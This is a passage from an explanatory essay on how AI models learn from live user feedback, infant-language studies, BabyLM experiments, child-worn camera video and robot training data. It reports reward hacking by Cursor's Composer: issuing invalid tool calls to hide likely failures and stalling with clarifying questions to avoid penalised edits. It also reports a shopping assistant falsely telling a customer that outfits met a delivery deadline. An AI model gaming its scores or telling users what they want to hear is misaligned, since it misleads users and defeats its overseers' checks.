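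In March 2026, Cursor described doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so they wanted feedback from real people. The system collects billions of tokens from live sessions, converts users' reactions into scores, and adjusts the model's weights. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours, so the model can change several times a day.

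Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. Edits by the improved version were 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model also responded 10.3 percent faster. These changes are small, but they were measured on people doing their own work, unlike in most other experiments. Whether a programmer keeps an edit is also better evidence of its quality than a compliment, because the programmer has to keep working with the code.

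Composer also learned two ways to raise its score without helping anyone. It reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which are instructions in a particular format. Cursor's engineers originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept the failure from counting. The engineers then started counting invalid calls as failures.

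Composer's other, subtler trick was to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its score depended on the quality of its edits, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Some of the questions were presumably sensible, and Cursor wants its model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the score never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, so the number of edits began to fall steeply. The engineers noticed and changed the score.

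An office worker who avoids blame by sending endless queries has learned something similar, and so had the Instagram software that asked only about shirts and the time of day. Each learned how its performance was scored, which is real knowledge but not what anyone wanted it to learn. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users notice when nothing gets done. But the users did not fix either problem themselves, and Cursor's engineers had to work out what was happening. Live feedback is also only part of the training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later version that learned mainly from large amounts of code and from tasks in simulated sessions.

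Shopping logs record people's choices even more clearly. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on logs from a shopping assistant on JD.com, a large Chinese online shop. They first rewarded the model for giving a high rank to whatever the customer eventually bought. Then they used customers' replies, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues did.

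After training, the model ranked the purchased item first in 42.1 percent of new cases, up from 26.8 percent. Nearly all of this improvement came from training on purchases, which taught the model what people tend to buy. The share of its replies that dealt with the customer's next objection, as rated by another model, rose from about 54 to 60 percent. Most of that increase came from training on replies, from which the model learned something about how to serve customers.

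Zhang and colleagues sorted the useful replies by type. In about two-thirds, the customer stated a requirement that the assistant could have inferred from the customer's profile, the conversation or common sense. An experienced shop assistant would know such things without being told. Removing these replies from the training data reduced the model's performance more than removing any other type. In one case, a customer wanted a birthday present for a friend. The original model suggested mostly skincare, while the trained model's first suggestion was a box of preserved roses, which the customer had bought.

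That is close to the social judgement Collins has in mind, although it is one example the researchers chose to show. The assistant also learned from logs of past purchases, so nobody knows whether customers would have bought more from the trained version.

### Whether feedback from users is too noisy

Real user feedback is unreliable because people complain about good answers, ask for things they later regret, and praise a chatbot for the wrong reasons. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that some of the rare praise came from people who had got a model to give a harmful answer. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would therefore make it easier to misuse.

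Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than the ones they planned to train, answer each request twice, once taking the user's complaint into account and once using only the original request. A scoring model preferred the complaint-informed answer 48 percent of the time when it could see the complaint, and 19 percent of the time when it could not.

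They then trained two small models on these answers and tested them on two sets of questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. With data from WildChat, the results were:

| Model and test | Before training | Trained on fresh answers | Trained on answers that used the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, short questions (MT-Bench) | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, short questions (MT-Bench) | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
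| Vicuna-7B, harder questions (WildBench) | 26.0 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral-7B, harder questions (WildBench) | −19.01 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

The complaints helped on the short questions but hurt on the harder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder questions stated precisely what the user wanted. A model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid may stop following such instructions closely.

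In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied that the feedback is useful and the judges are at fault. Liu and colleagues had criticised their earlier method of learning from users' reactions. In the new work, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked two models to improve faulty answers, with and without the user's feedback, and then checked whether each new answer resolved the problem.

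On 1,000 cases from real conversations, feedback raised the share of resolved problems from 70 to 89 percent for the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26 to 53 percent for the smaller one, Qwen3-8B. When only the answer written with feedback had solved the problem, a judge model should always have preferred that answer, but it did so only 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one.

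If that is right, Liu and colleagues' scoring model may have overlooked the improvements that feedback produced. But for the real conversations, the researchers counted a problem as resolved if the new answer did what the user's feedback asked for. A model that has read the feedback is bound to do better on this measure, even if the user was mistaken, in which case a judge who preferred the other answer might have had a good reason. A human annotator who rechecked a sample of these verdicts agreed with them only weakly, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

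Don-Yehiya and colleagues' other experiment avoids most of this problem. They put errors into good answers to 500 hard questions. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database became an instruction to delete all of them. Because the researchers introduced the errors themselves, they knew what counted as a correction, and agreement with the human annotator was much better, at 0.81. Feedback that explained the fix raised the larger model's success from 86.3 to 95.6 percent and the smaller one's from 42.7 to 77.9 percent. In a smaller test, just telling a model that something was wrong also helped, by 3.4 points for the larger model and 10.3 for the smaller.

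In this experiment too, the judge often missed the correction. When the larger model was right only with feedback, the judge preferred the correct answer just 54.6 percent of the time. It seemed to give too much weight to tone and layout, which models tended to polish when they had no feedback to use.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that the judge fails because the feedback contains something that is not in the models' weights, so models could not replace it by teaching one another. That would mean users supply knowledge that training on existing text had missed. However, one of their own checks makes this explanation less convincing. When the judge compared the original answers with versions containing errors, it chose correctly at least 96 percent of the time. It could usually recognise the error when little else differed, so differences in style, rather than missing knowledge, may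 explain its failures. The human annotators also found it very hard to compare long answers in detail.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how a judge can make the opposite error and accept a response that doesn't solve the problem. A customer wanted only outfits that could arrive the same day, and the original assistant listed several that would arrive the next day. The trained assistant recommended sets from two of the same brands, said they met the deadline, and mentioned 30-minute delivery. The judge marked the problem as solved. If these were the same sets, they would still have arrived the next day, and the assistant had only learned to say what the customer wanted to hear.

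This matters for nearly all of the training results, because most of them rely on a model as judge. Jin and colleagues also used a model to filter their data, discarding any rewrite it scored below the original. On the test with real users' requests, training on rewrites gained 23.4 points with filtering and only 2.5 without it. They conclude that feedback is noisy and needs filtering. That could easily be true even if such a filter also removes some real corrections, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest it may.

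The most trustworthy results are therefore the ones that depend least on a model's evaluation, such as Krishna and colleagues' gain in recognition, the purchases on JD.com and the edits that stayed in people's code. These results all show that systems can learn from users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments show that feedback helps a model correct an answer while the feedback is in its context, but the experiments didn't change the model's weights, so nothing carried over to the next conversation.

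### Preferences, skills and facts

Sorted by what the system mainly learned, the results look like this:

| What it learned | Experiment | Whose feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Krishna and colleagues: what photographs show | Instagram users |
| Preferences | Jin and colleagues: what suits an individual | WildChat users |
| Preferences | Kleine Buening and colleagues: general style, and one person's taste | WildChat users for style, simulated users for taste |
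| Preferences | Wang and colleagues: format, length and tone | Simulated users |
| Preferences | Cursor: which suggestions programmers accept | Programmers |
| Preferences | Zhang and colleagues: what shoppers buy | JD.com customers |
| Task skill | Zhang and colleagues: meeting customers' requirements | JD.com customers |
| Task skill | Jin and colleagues: maths and science problems | Simulated users |
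| Task skill | Jackson and colleagues: edits that programmers keep | Programmers |
| Task skill, with mixed results | Liu and colleagues: answering short and hard questions | WildChat users |
| Task skill, for one answer only | Don-Yehiya and colleagues: correcting errors | Real and simulated users |

The boundary between preferences and norms is not sharp. One person's dislike of numbered lists is a preference, but if nearly everyone in a community dislikes something, that is a norm, and a newcomer needs to know it. Learning from many people should therefore teach a model more about norms than learning a lot about a few people. Jin and colleagues found some support for this. Training on 1,268 users with a few conversations each worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten users.

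But these are the norms of people typing requests to a chatbot. Jin and colleagues examined 5,000 WildChat users and found that 84.5 percent preferred serious, formal answers, while only 4.9 percent preferred casual, humorous ones. The same people presumably enjoy humor in other settings, such as at dinner, so a model could learn from them how a chatbot should behave without learning much about how a dinner guest should.

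Chatbots learn few facts from their users because people mostly ask about things they don't know, and so can't easily correct the answers. People do know a great deal about their own jobs, families and towns, but much of that applies only to them, so it belongs in a note saved for that user. Users may also be wrong or lying. Krishna and colleagues got around part of this problem by having their software ask people about their own photographs, which nearly every user knew well.

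## Whether taking part teaches more than reading or watching

The software that asked Instagram users about their photographs learned much more from their replies than from the same number of examples in existing image collections. That may be because it chose the questions and got answers to them, or because the replies were better training data. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to give one learner a live exchange and another a recording of much the same material. Psychologists have done this with babies, and AI researchers have recently tried related comparisons with small models.

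### Babies who heard Mandarin

Young babies can hear differences between speech sounds from any language, but between six and twelve months they get much worse at hearing the ones their own language doesn't use. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tested whether a few hours of a foreign language could reverse this decline in 32 American nine-month-olds whose families spoke only English. Half came to the laboratory for twelve 25-minute sessions of Mandarin over four weeks. A native speaker sat about three feet away, read children's books aloud and played with toys, often looking at the babies and using their names. The other half had the same kind of sessions in English.

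For the test, a loudspeaker repeated one Mandarin syllable and sometimes switched to another with a slightly different first consonant, a difference that English doesn't have. The babies had already learned that a mechanical toy, such as a bear pounding a drum, would start moving after a switch, so a baby who heard the difference would turn to look. The Mandarin group scored 65.7 percent and the English group 56.7 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. After five hours of Mandarin, the Mandarin group did about as well as babies raised in Taiwan. They took the test between two and twelve days after their last session, and those who waited longer did no worse.

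Kuhl and colleagues then gave 32 more babies the same material on professionally made DVDs. Half the babies got picture and sound, and half got sound only. The DVDs used the same four speakers, filmed from a baby's position so that they seemed to be looking at the viewer. These babies heard 50% more syllables than the babies in the live sessions, but they did no better on the test than babies who had heard only English.

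The groups were small, and six of the 16 babies in the live Mandarin group didn't finish, compared with one of the 16 who watched the video. Perhaps the babies who disliked sitting with a stranger left, and the ones who stayed were unusually attentive. The English group lost five babies, so comparing the live Mandarin group with it is fairer than comparing it with the video group. Conboy (2015) describes a later experiment with the same schedule that gives the finding some support. In it, babies learned Spanish speech sounds from live tutors, as measured by their brain activity.

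In the University of Washington's announcement of the 2003 results, Kuhl said babies could learn this way "only if the language is produced by a human". That is too strong as a general rule about what babies can learn from recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites a study in which three weeks of daily videos restored babies' ability to tell apart faces of another race. In another study, one-year-olds regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home while their parents did other things. Speech may be a special case, or it may just be harder to learn from recordings.

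Kuhl's later work also qualified the rule. In 2018, Lytle, Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl gave nine-month-olds a touch screen that let them start foreign-language video clips. Some babies used it alone and others used it with another baby. Brain measurements showed that babies learned more with a partner, although the partner presumably knew no more of the language than they did.

### Why a live speaker might help

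Psychologists call the interaction between a live speaker and a baby contingent, because each responds to what the other has just done. If the baby drops a ring, the speaker may say something about it, whereas a DVD just keeps playing. But live speakers differ from DVDs in other ways too, and for machines it matters which difference affected the baby's learning.

Greater attention is the simplest explanation for why babies learn more from people than from recordings, but it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. An observer in Kuhl and colleagues' study rated the babies' attention from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.53 for live Mandarin, 2.79 for video and 1.48 for sound alone. The babies who watched the video paid much more attention than those who only heard the sound, but they learned no more. Motivation may also matter. According to UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn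 When With a Peer* (2018), company increases a baby's arousal, which improves learning.

Timing is another possible explanation, and *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment that tested it more directly. Some mothers responded to their nine-month-olds' babbling immediately, either with a vowel or with a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Other babies heard recordings of their mothers' responses that were out of step with their babbling. Only the babies who got timely replies began to babble more like their mothers, producing more vowels if they had heard vowels and more syllables if they had heard words. Babies in both groups heard similar responses from their own mothers, so the timing probably made the difference.

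Kuhl and colleagues also point to research on songbirds. Young zebra finches usually have to see an adult tutor to learn his song, but blindfolded ones can learn it if they can peck and groom with him. Young birds can even learn from recordings if they press a key to play them. These birds have no tutor, so control over the recording may sometimes be enough for learning.

Children don't always learn more by taking part, either. In *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video*, 64 toddlers saw a woman name an unfamiliar object, in person or on video. She spoke either to the child or to another adult. The toddlers were more likely to learn the word when she spoke to the other adult, both in person and on video. So children can learn words from other people's conversations, which gives some reason to hope that machines could learn from transcripts and forum threads.

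If live speakers help babies only by holding their attention or exciting them, there is no reason to expect a machine to benefit in the same way. A bored baby may learn nothing from a DVD, but a training algorithm adjusts a model's weights for every passage it processes. Timely replies are more relevant to a machine, because they can correct the learner's own mistakes.

### Small language models with a teacher

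The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition in which researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear while growing up. In 2025, the organisers added a track for models that learn through interaction, described in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). A small "student" model could learn from a larger "teacher" model, which might score the student's writing, comment on it or write something in response. The student could receive at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and write at most 100 million of its own. Teams could not give the student access to the teacher's weights or the probabilities the teacher assigned to each word.

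The organisers provided a baseline for teams to beat, which works rather like a writing lesson:

1. The student, which uses the old GPT-2 Small design, receives the first half of a passage and writes a continuation.
2. The teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, revises the continuation to make it grammatical, coherent and relevant.
3. The student trains on the corrected passage by predicting each next word.
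4. It then trains to favour the teacher's version over its own.

This continues for 20 rounds, each with new passages. The winning team instead had the student continue a story and the teacher score the result for coherence, readability and creativity. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring continuations more likely.

The table compares these two models with two that learned from text alone. One part of the human-likeness score measures whether people read more slowly at words that are hard for a model to predict.

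| Model | Training | Human-likeness | Language tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Text alone | 17.1 | 55.4 | 36.2 |
| Interaction baseline | Teacher's corrections | 20.4 | 54.1 | 37.3 |
| Interaction winner | Teacher's scores | 20.8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | Text alone | 24.2 | 62.7 | 43.5 |

The winner beat the baseline by only 0.3 points, and scores were generally higher in the ordinary text track. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as pretraining on text. But GPT-BERT has a better design than GPT-2, which must explain much of its lead. The first two rows are a fairer comparison because both models use the GPT-2 design. Corrections raised the human-likeness score by 3.3 points and lowered the score on language tasks by 1.3, so they made little difference overall.

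Even a clear gain would have been hard to interpret, because the teacher model had learned from far more text than the student was allowed. Its corrections pass on some of that learning, so the student might benefit from them just as it would from better books. The student's writing also serves no practical purpose in the exchange. A clear sentence earns it only a score, whereas a child can get milk by asking for it clearly.

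A learner may also need to know a fair amount before conversation helps. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach small language models to give relevant replies, which such models did poorly. Asked what it liked to do in summer, one from an earlier BabyLM competition answered that winter was about to begin and that the months were "hotter and colder". The researchers had a teacher model rewrite a student model's replies in excerpts from telephone conversations, then trained the student to prefer the rewritten versions. The student's replies became more grammatical and coherent. Adapting the teacher's language to the student's level, as parents do, added little. Models trained on fewer than 100 million words struggled to keep a conversation going and improved inconsistently, whereas babies benefit from conversation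 long before they have heard that many words.

### Training on conversations with children

Researchers can also change what the model reads rather than add a teacher. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a small model only on transcripts of young children talking with their caregivers. The training text contained 10 million words, divided into groups of three consecutive turns. In one group, a child says "all gone", his mother asks where the kitty is, and the child says "all gone" again.

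They compared this model with the BabyLM interaction baseline. In each of these tests, the model has to assign a higher probability to the right one of two options, so guessing gives 50 percent:

| Test | Dialogue-only model | Interaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence (BLiMP) | 56.05 | 72.16 |
| The same, using only words found in the children's transcripts (Zorro) | 65.5 | 77.7 |
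| Choosing the child's real reply over a random one of the same length | 64.3 | 58.1 |

The dialogue-only model was much worse than the baseline at grammar but better at predicting how a conversation would continue. Some of its weakness in grammar is due to vocabulary, since the gap was smaller when the test used familiar words. The baseline had also learned from the full BabyLM collection, which is ten times as large and includes books and film subtitles, so the comparison doesn't show that dialogue is worse than an equal amount of other text. But training only on conversation with young children didn't give the model the general command of grammar that children eventually get.

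Padovani and colleagues then tried to improve the model's conversational ability. One method trained it to prefer a child's real reply to a random one, and its score on new examples of the reply test rose from 64.3 to 68.4. When they instead used a larger model's imitations of a child's replies, the score rose only to 64.9. A large model can easily imitate a child's simple language, but its replies apparently lacked something that the real ones had.

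The other method was closer to taking part. The model replied to a parent's remark, and reinforcement learning rewarded it according to one of four scores, such as how closely its reply resembled a larger model's. All four versions did slightly worse on the reply test after this training, scoring between 60.6 and 63.7. Three got better at tracking which objects were in which box, while the fourth got much worse. None improved noticeably at grammar.

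In this experiment, studying other people's conversations worked better than practising with a machine. The reply test favoured the first method, because the test used the same kind of real replies as that method's training. Padovani and colleagues describe their work as a pilot study and did not search for the best training settings. Some of the reinforcement learning was also unstable. I would not conclude much from this experiment about practice with a person.

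Earlier studies that Padovani and colleagues review had similar results. In one, Nikolaus and Fourtassi rewarded a model for sentences that a parent would be unlikely to question. The model produced fewer ungrammatical sentences but did not reliably improve on grammar tests. Ma, Wang and Chai had more success with a student model that alternated between ordinary training and comparing its attempts with a teacher's. It learned words better than a model given only ordinary training. This kind of interaction seems to teach little beyond the particular thing it rewards.

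Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, warn against using language models to draw conclusions about children. The supposedly child-like training data varies widely, and only about 10 percent of the text used to train the winning entry in the second BabyLM Challenge was speech to children. The models also typically process the same text three to ten times, whereas a child hears a remark once. Bazin and colleagues found that making the data more child-like has limited and mixed effects on grammar scores, and they infer that the models learn differently from children in important ways.

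The results may not apply to large models either. Models this small often can't follow an ordinary conversation. Larger ones already use corrections well within a single chat, so they have a better chance of learning from corrections.

### Learning words from one child's video

A model that learns from head-mounted camera footage only watches events that the wearer took part in. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of such video from a single child. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) explains how it worked. One neural network converted a video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for words that someone said. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the words came from about the same moment, and less alike when they didn't.

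For a batch of N frames and utterances, the algorithm tries to make this quantity small:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

Here v is a frame's list of numbers, u is an utterance's list, and their dot product measures how well they match. The fraction is the probability of picking the right utterance for frame i from all N in the batch, and τ controls how much a slightly better match counts. The algorithm also does the reverse, picking the right frame for each utterance. The training data doesn't label which word goes with which object. But if people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, and seldom say it otherwise, connecting the word with the object makes the right pairs easier to pick.

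In the test, the model received a word and had to choose the matching picture from four. It was right 61.6 percent of the time across 22 common categories, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7 percent on the same test.

Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with about 500 hours of video from three children, using software to transcribe the speech. On a new test with 41 categories, the best models for the three children scored 51, 49 and 43 percent. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things out of view. For the original child, using about 3.5 times as much video raised accuracy on the first test only to 63.2 percent. Vong and Lake suggest that the extra footage contained much the same scenes and talk.

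So a learner can pick up the names of many everyday things without taking part. But the test pictures came from the child's own videos, which made them unusually familiar to the model. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the same method. It scored 70.2 percent on a cleaner, 15-category version of the original test, but only 34.3 percent on pictures from a standard collection, covering 65 categories whose names it had encountered. The model had learned to recognise that family's objects, such as its chairs, much better than objects of the same kinds in general.

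### Why 863 hours of infant video taught models so little

In a larger test, *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, May 2026), researchers at Meta and several universities trained models on 863 hours of video from cameras that babies and toddlers wore at home. To find out how much it matters whether people talk about what the child can see, they also trained models on three other collections, using similar amounts of data.

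To measure how closely speech matched sight in each collection, they used an existing model to score the similarity between each image and the words that went with it. They then shuffled the words among the images and scored the new pairs. If people always talked about what was in view, the real pairs would score much higher than the shuffled ones. If their talk had nothing to do with it, shuffling would make no difference. The researchers summarised the difference with a statistic called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

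$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_s P(s)\log_2\frac{P(s)}{M(s)}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_s Q(s)\log_2\frac{Q(s)}{M(s)}$$

P(s) is the share of real pairs with similarity score s, Q(s) is the share of shuffled pairs with that score, and M(s) is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the real and shuffled scores have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

Infant video scored 0.012 and captioned photographs scored 0.916. If every pair's similarity were either high or low, a score of 0.012 would mean that about 56 percent of real pairs and 44 percent of shuffled pairs had high similarity. A score of 0.916 would mean that about 99 percent of real pairs and 1 percent of shuffled pairs did.

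Lin and colleagues trained two types of vision-language model on each collection. One learned to match images with words, much as Vong's did, and the other learned to write captions. They tested both on matching words and sentences to pictures, where guessing gives 50 percent:

| Training data | Match between speech and sight | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' first-person video | 0.012 | 53.6 | 50.5 |
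| Adults' first-person video | 0.017 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

The models that learned from infant video did little better than guessing. This test was harder than Vong's because it covered rare words as well as common ones, included adjectives and grammar, and did not use pictures from the children's homes. But a leading captioning model with ordinary large-scale training scored 93.4 percent, so it is possible to do well on the test.

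Parents often talk about things that aren't there. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, studied video from 19 children and found that only 12.64 percent of utterances closely matched what the child could see. One adult told a child, "when we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows". The share was about twice as high in some families as in others. Tan and colleagues measured the match with CLIP, but people asked to pair utterances with frames succeeded with some pairs that CLIP scored poorly. Lin and colleagues' measure uses similar models, so it may also miss connections that a person would notice.

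To test whether poor matching caused the poor results, Lin and colleagues shuffled the captions on the photographs. The matching model's score fell from 66.5 to 65.9 with a quarter of the captions shuffled, to 64.6 with half, and to 61.2 with three-quarters. With all of them shuffled, it fell to 48.8, which is no better than guessing. So matching matters, but the model still performed surprisingly well when most of the captions were shuffled.

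If only about one utterance in eight matches the scene, as Tan and colleagues found, infant video is like a set of photographs with seven-eighths of the captions shuffled. A straight line between the last two results gives a score of about 55 for that much shuffling, close to the 53.6 the model got from infant video. The comparison is very rough, because a captioned photograph is much clearer than a frame from a camera on a toddler's head, but it suggests that the scarcity of clear examples could explain most of the failure.

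Scarce examples are not the whole problem, however, because children learn to talk in these same homes. Lin and colleagues therefore think better algorithms could learn more from the same video. They suggest using gaze and pointing to work out what a speaker means, and connecting words to things that appeared earlier or will appear soon. They have set up a public challenge to develop better algorithms, in which entrants may train only on the infant video. A good result would be strong evidence that the algorithm was the main problem.

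In June 2026, Silva and colleagues tried something similar on the single child's video. The original method pairs each utterance with one frame, but the object it mentions might be out of view at that moment or hidden among other things. Their method, BabyMind, divides several nearby frames into separate objects and follows each object from frame to frame. It then matches the utterance to the whole set of objects, so one good match can be enough. Accuracy on the 15 categories rose from 70.2 to 72.8 percent. The model got better at small or partly hidden things, such as baskets (29 to 42 percent) and feet (26 to 39), but worse at balls (86 to 75).

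On the pictures from the standard collection, the new method raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, to 35.4 percent. Silva and colleagues report only one training run per model, so chance may account for some of these differences. Their method also gets object outlines from outside segmentation software, so the model didn't learn to see objects from the child's video alone. Looking for objects first probably helps a bit, but it hasn't closed the gap.

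Children might learn language so efficiently because they can see what people are talking about, but current methods don't reproduce that advantage. After Lin and colleagues trained their models with images from the infant video, the matching model's score on language tests fell from 72.4 to 71.4, and the captioning model's fell from 58.8 to 54.6.

### What the camera misses

The models' experience differed from a child's. The footage came from 31 children, so the models got about 28 hours from each, whereas a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. A child also sees the same dog and cup every day, while the models saw small parts of many homes.

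The camera also doesn't record what the child wants or what he feels with his hands. Suppose a toddler reaches for a cup and his father says "cup". The toddler was already thinking about the cup because he wanted it, and he can feel it when he grasps it. The video shows a cup, a table, a sleeve and part of his father. A clever algorithm could use the reaching hand as a clue, but it can't reach for something else to find out what that is called.

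This doesn't mean that a machine has to take part to learn. Suppose a model learns by talking to people, and somebody saves the whole exchange, including the model's own words and every score it received. An exact copy of the model from before those conversations could go through the same training steps on that record and end up with the same weights, without talking to anyone. A baby who watched a perfect film of another baby's day, however, would not learn the same things.

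Taking part therefore helps a machine by changing which examples it gets, since they can include answers to its own questions and corrections of its own mistakes. A good experiment would test how much of this benefit can be passed on to other machines by giving the saved conversation to a model with different gaps in its knowledge and measuring how much less it learned than the model that took part. None of these studies made that comparison.

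## Whether robots working among people learn what conversation leaves out

Records of movement are harder to reuse than saved conversations, which can help train almost any language model because words are the same whoever typed them. The joint angles that bring one robot's hand to a cup will take a longer-armed robot's hand past it, and a video of a person reaching for the cup doesn't record joint angles. Still, robots might add the most by learning about movement, since models that learned from text did worst at predicting what people report about their own bodies.

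### Where robot data comes from

People had been writing online for decades before anyone trained a large language model on the results. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, points out that robots have no comparable stock of good public data. Hardly anyone has had a reason to drive a robot round a kitchen, and a factory robot that repeats one programmed movement all day gives a learner very little. Developers therefore have to make their own data, mostly in four ways:

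| Method | What it records | What it loses | What limits its scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person steers the robot | Camera images, joint positions and the movements that followed | Usually touch, and the operator's reasons | Every hour needs a robot and a person |
| First-person video of people at work | What the wearer saw, and estimates of where the hands were | Touch, force and the wearer's reasons | Hand tracking, and the difference between human and robot hands |
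| Simulation | Every position and force in the simulated scene | Whatever the designers left out | The work of building realistic scenes |
| The robot's own attempts | Images, movements and whether the attempt succeeded | Often the reason it failed | Someone has to supervise, judge and reset the scene |

Steering, which engineers call teleoperation, has long been one of the most common methods. A person uses controls to move the robot through a task, such as folding a shirt. The recording suits the robot exactly because the operator can't demonstrate anything the robot can't do. But operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes them clumsy. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of what they record is useful.

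The missing sense of touch may matter less than it seems. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the test's designer says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. When he visited Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, he learned that its robots did both by vision alone, after enough demonstrations. A camera can show peanut butter smearing and a key stopping short, so some of what people learn by touch is also visible. Vision won't always be enough, because a robot squeezing a ripe tomato too hard may see no sign of it until the tomato is crushed.

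### From a camera image to a joint movement

Physical Intelligence's model π*0.6 shows how a robot learns from these recordings. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and an instruction and produces movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) tested it on a robot with two arms, each with six joints and a simple gripper, so fourteen numbers describe the robot's position. The robot has one camera between its arms and one on each wrist.

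If someone asks for an espresso, the model receives the three images, the current joint positions and the request. It first writes a short description of the next step, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then produces 50 target positions for each second of movement, a total of 700 numbers.

To train the model, the algorithm compares its output with what the operator did next. It would be simplest to have the model predict the operator's movement directly, but there is often more than one good movement. If half the operators reach round a jug on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements goes straight into the jug. The part of π*0.6 that controls the arms therefore learns to turn random numbers into a plausible movement, by a method called flow matching. For a single joint, with invented numbers, it works like this:

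1. The recording shows that the operator moved the elbow to 40 degrees. Call this a.
2. The algorithm draws a random number, say 10. Call this ω.
3. It mixes the two in a random proportion η. With η at one half, the mixture is 25.
4. The network sees the mixture, the images and the instruction, and tries to predict ω − a, which is −30.
5. If it predicts −26, it is off by 4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the square of this error smaller.

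For all the joints together, training tries to reduce this quantity, where o stands for everything the robot observes and f is the network's prediction:

$$\left\lVert\, \omega - a - f\big(\eta a + (1-\eta)\,\omega,\; o\big) \right\rVert^2$$

When the robot is working, nobody knows a, so the model starts from a random number and subtracts its predicted difference in small steps. If it starts at 10 and its predictions stay close to −30, it ends up near 40. A different random start might take the robot round the other side of the jug.

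A robot that learns only by imitation is known to compound its errors. A small error puts it in a position slightly unlike any in the recordings, where it makes a larger one. Good operators rarely drop a cup, so their demonstrations contain few examples of what to do after dropping one.

### How much robots learn from videos of people's hands

Filming people at work is much cheaper than steering robots, because the people are doing the work anyway. In the largest experiment described in detail here, NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video, more time than a four-year-old has been awake. Software estimated the camera's movement and the positions of 21 points on the wearer's hand, then converted these into movements of a robot hand with 22 joints. The model learned to predict the movements from the images. The people filmed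 had no joint sensors, so the researchers put a placeholder where a robot's joint readings would normally go.

They then trained the model on demonstrations by the real robot, usually 100 for each task. The five tasks included unscrewing a bottle cap, separating one card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. The robot's average score for completing a task rose from 0.30 out of 1 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours.

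The model's error in predicting people's hand movements fell just as steadily, and the researchers fitted a formula to it:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

L is the error and D is the amount of video. Zheng and colleagues give D in hours, but they presumably mean thousands of hours, because otherwise the error would be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. If so, the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range they tested, and each doubling of the video removes about 0.002. The first doubling took 1,000 extra hours, and doubling the largest amount they tested would take another 20,000. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) mentions a project, Dyna-2, that has already used a million hours and also reports gains from scale.

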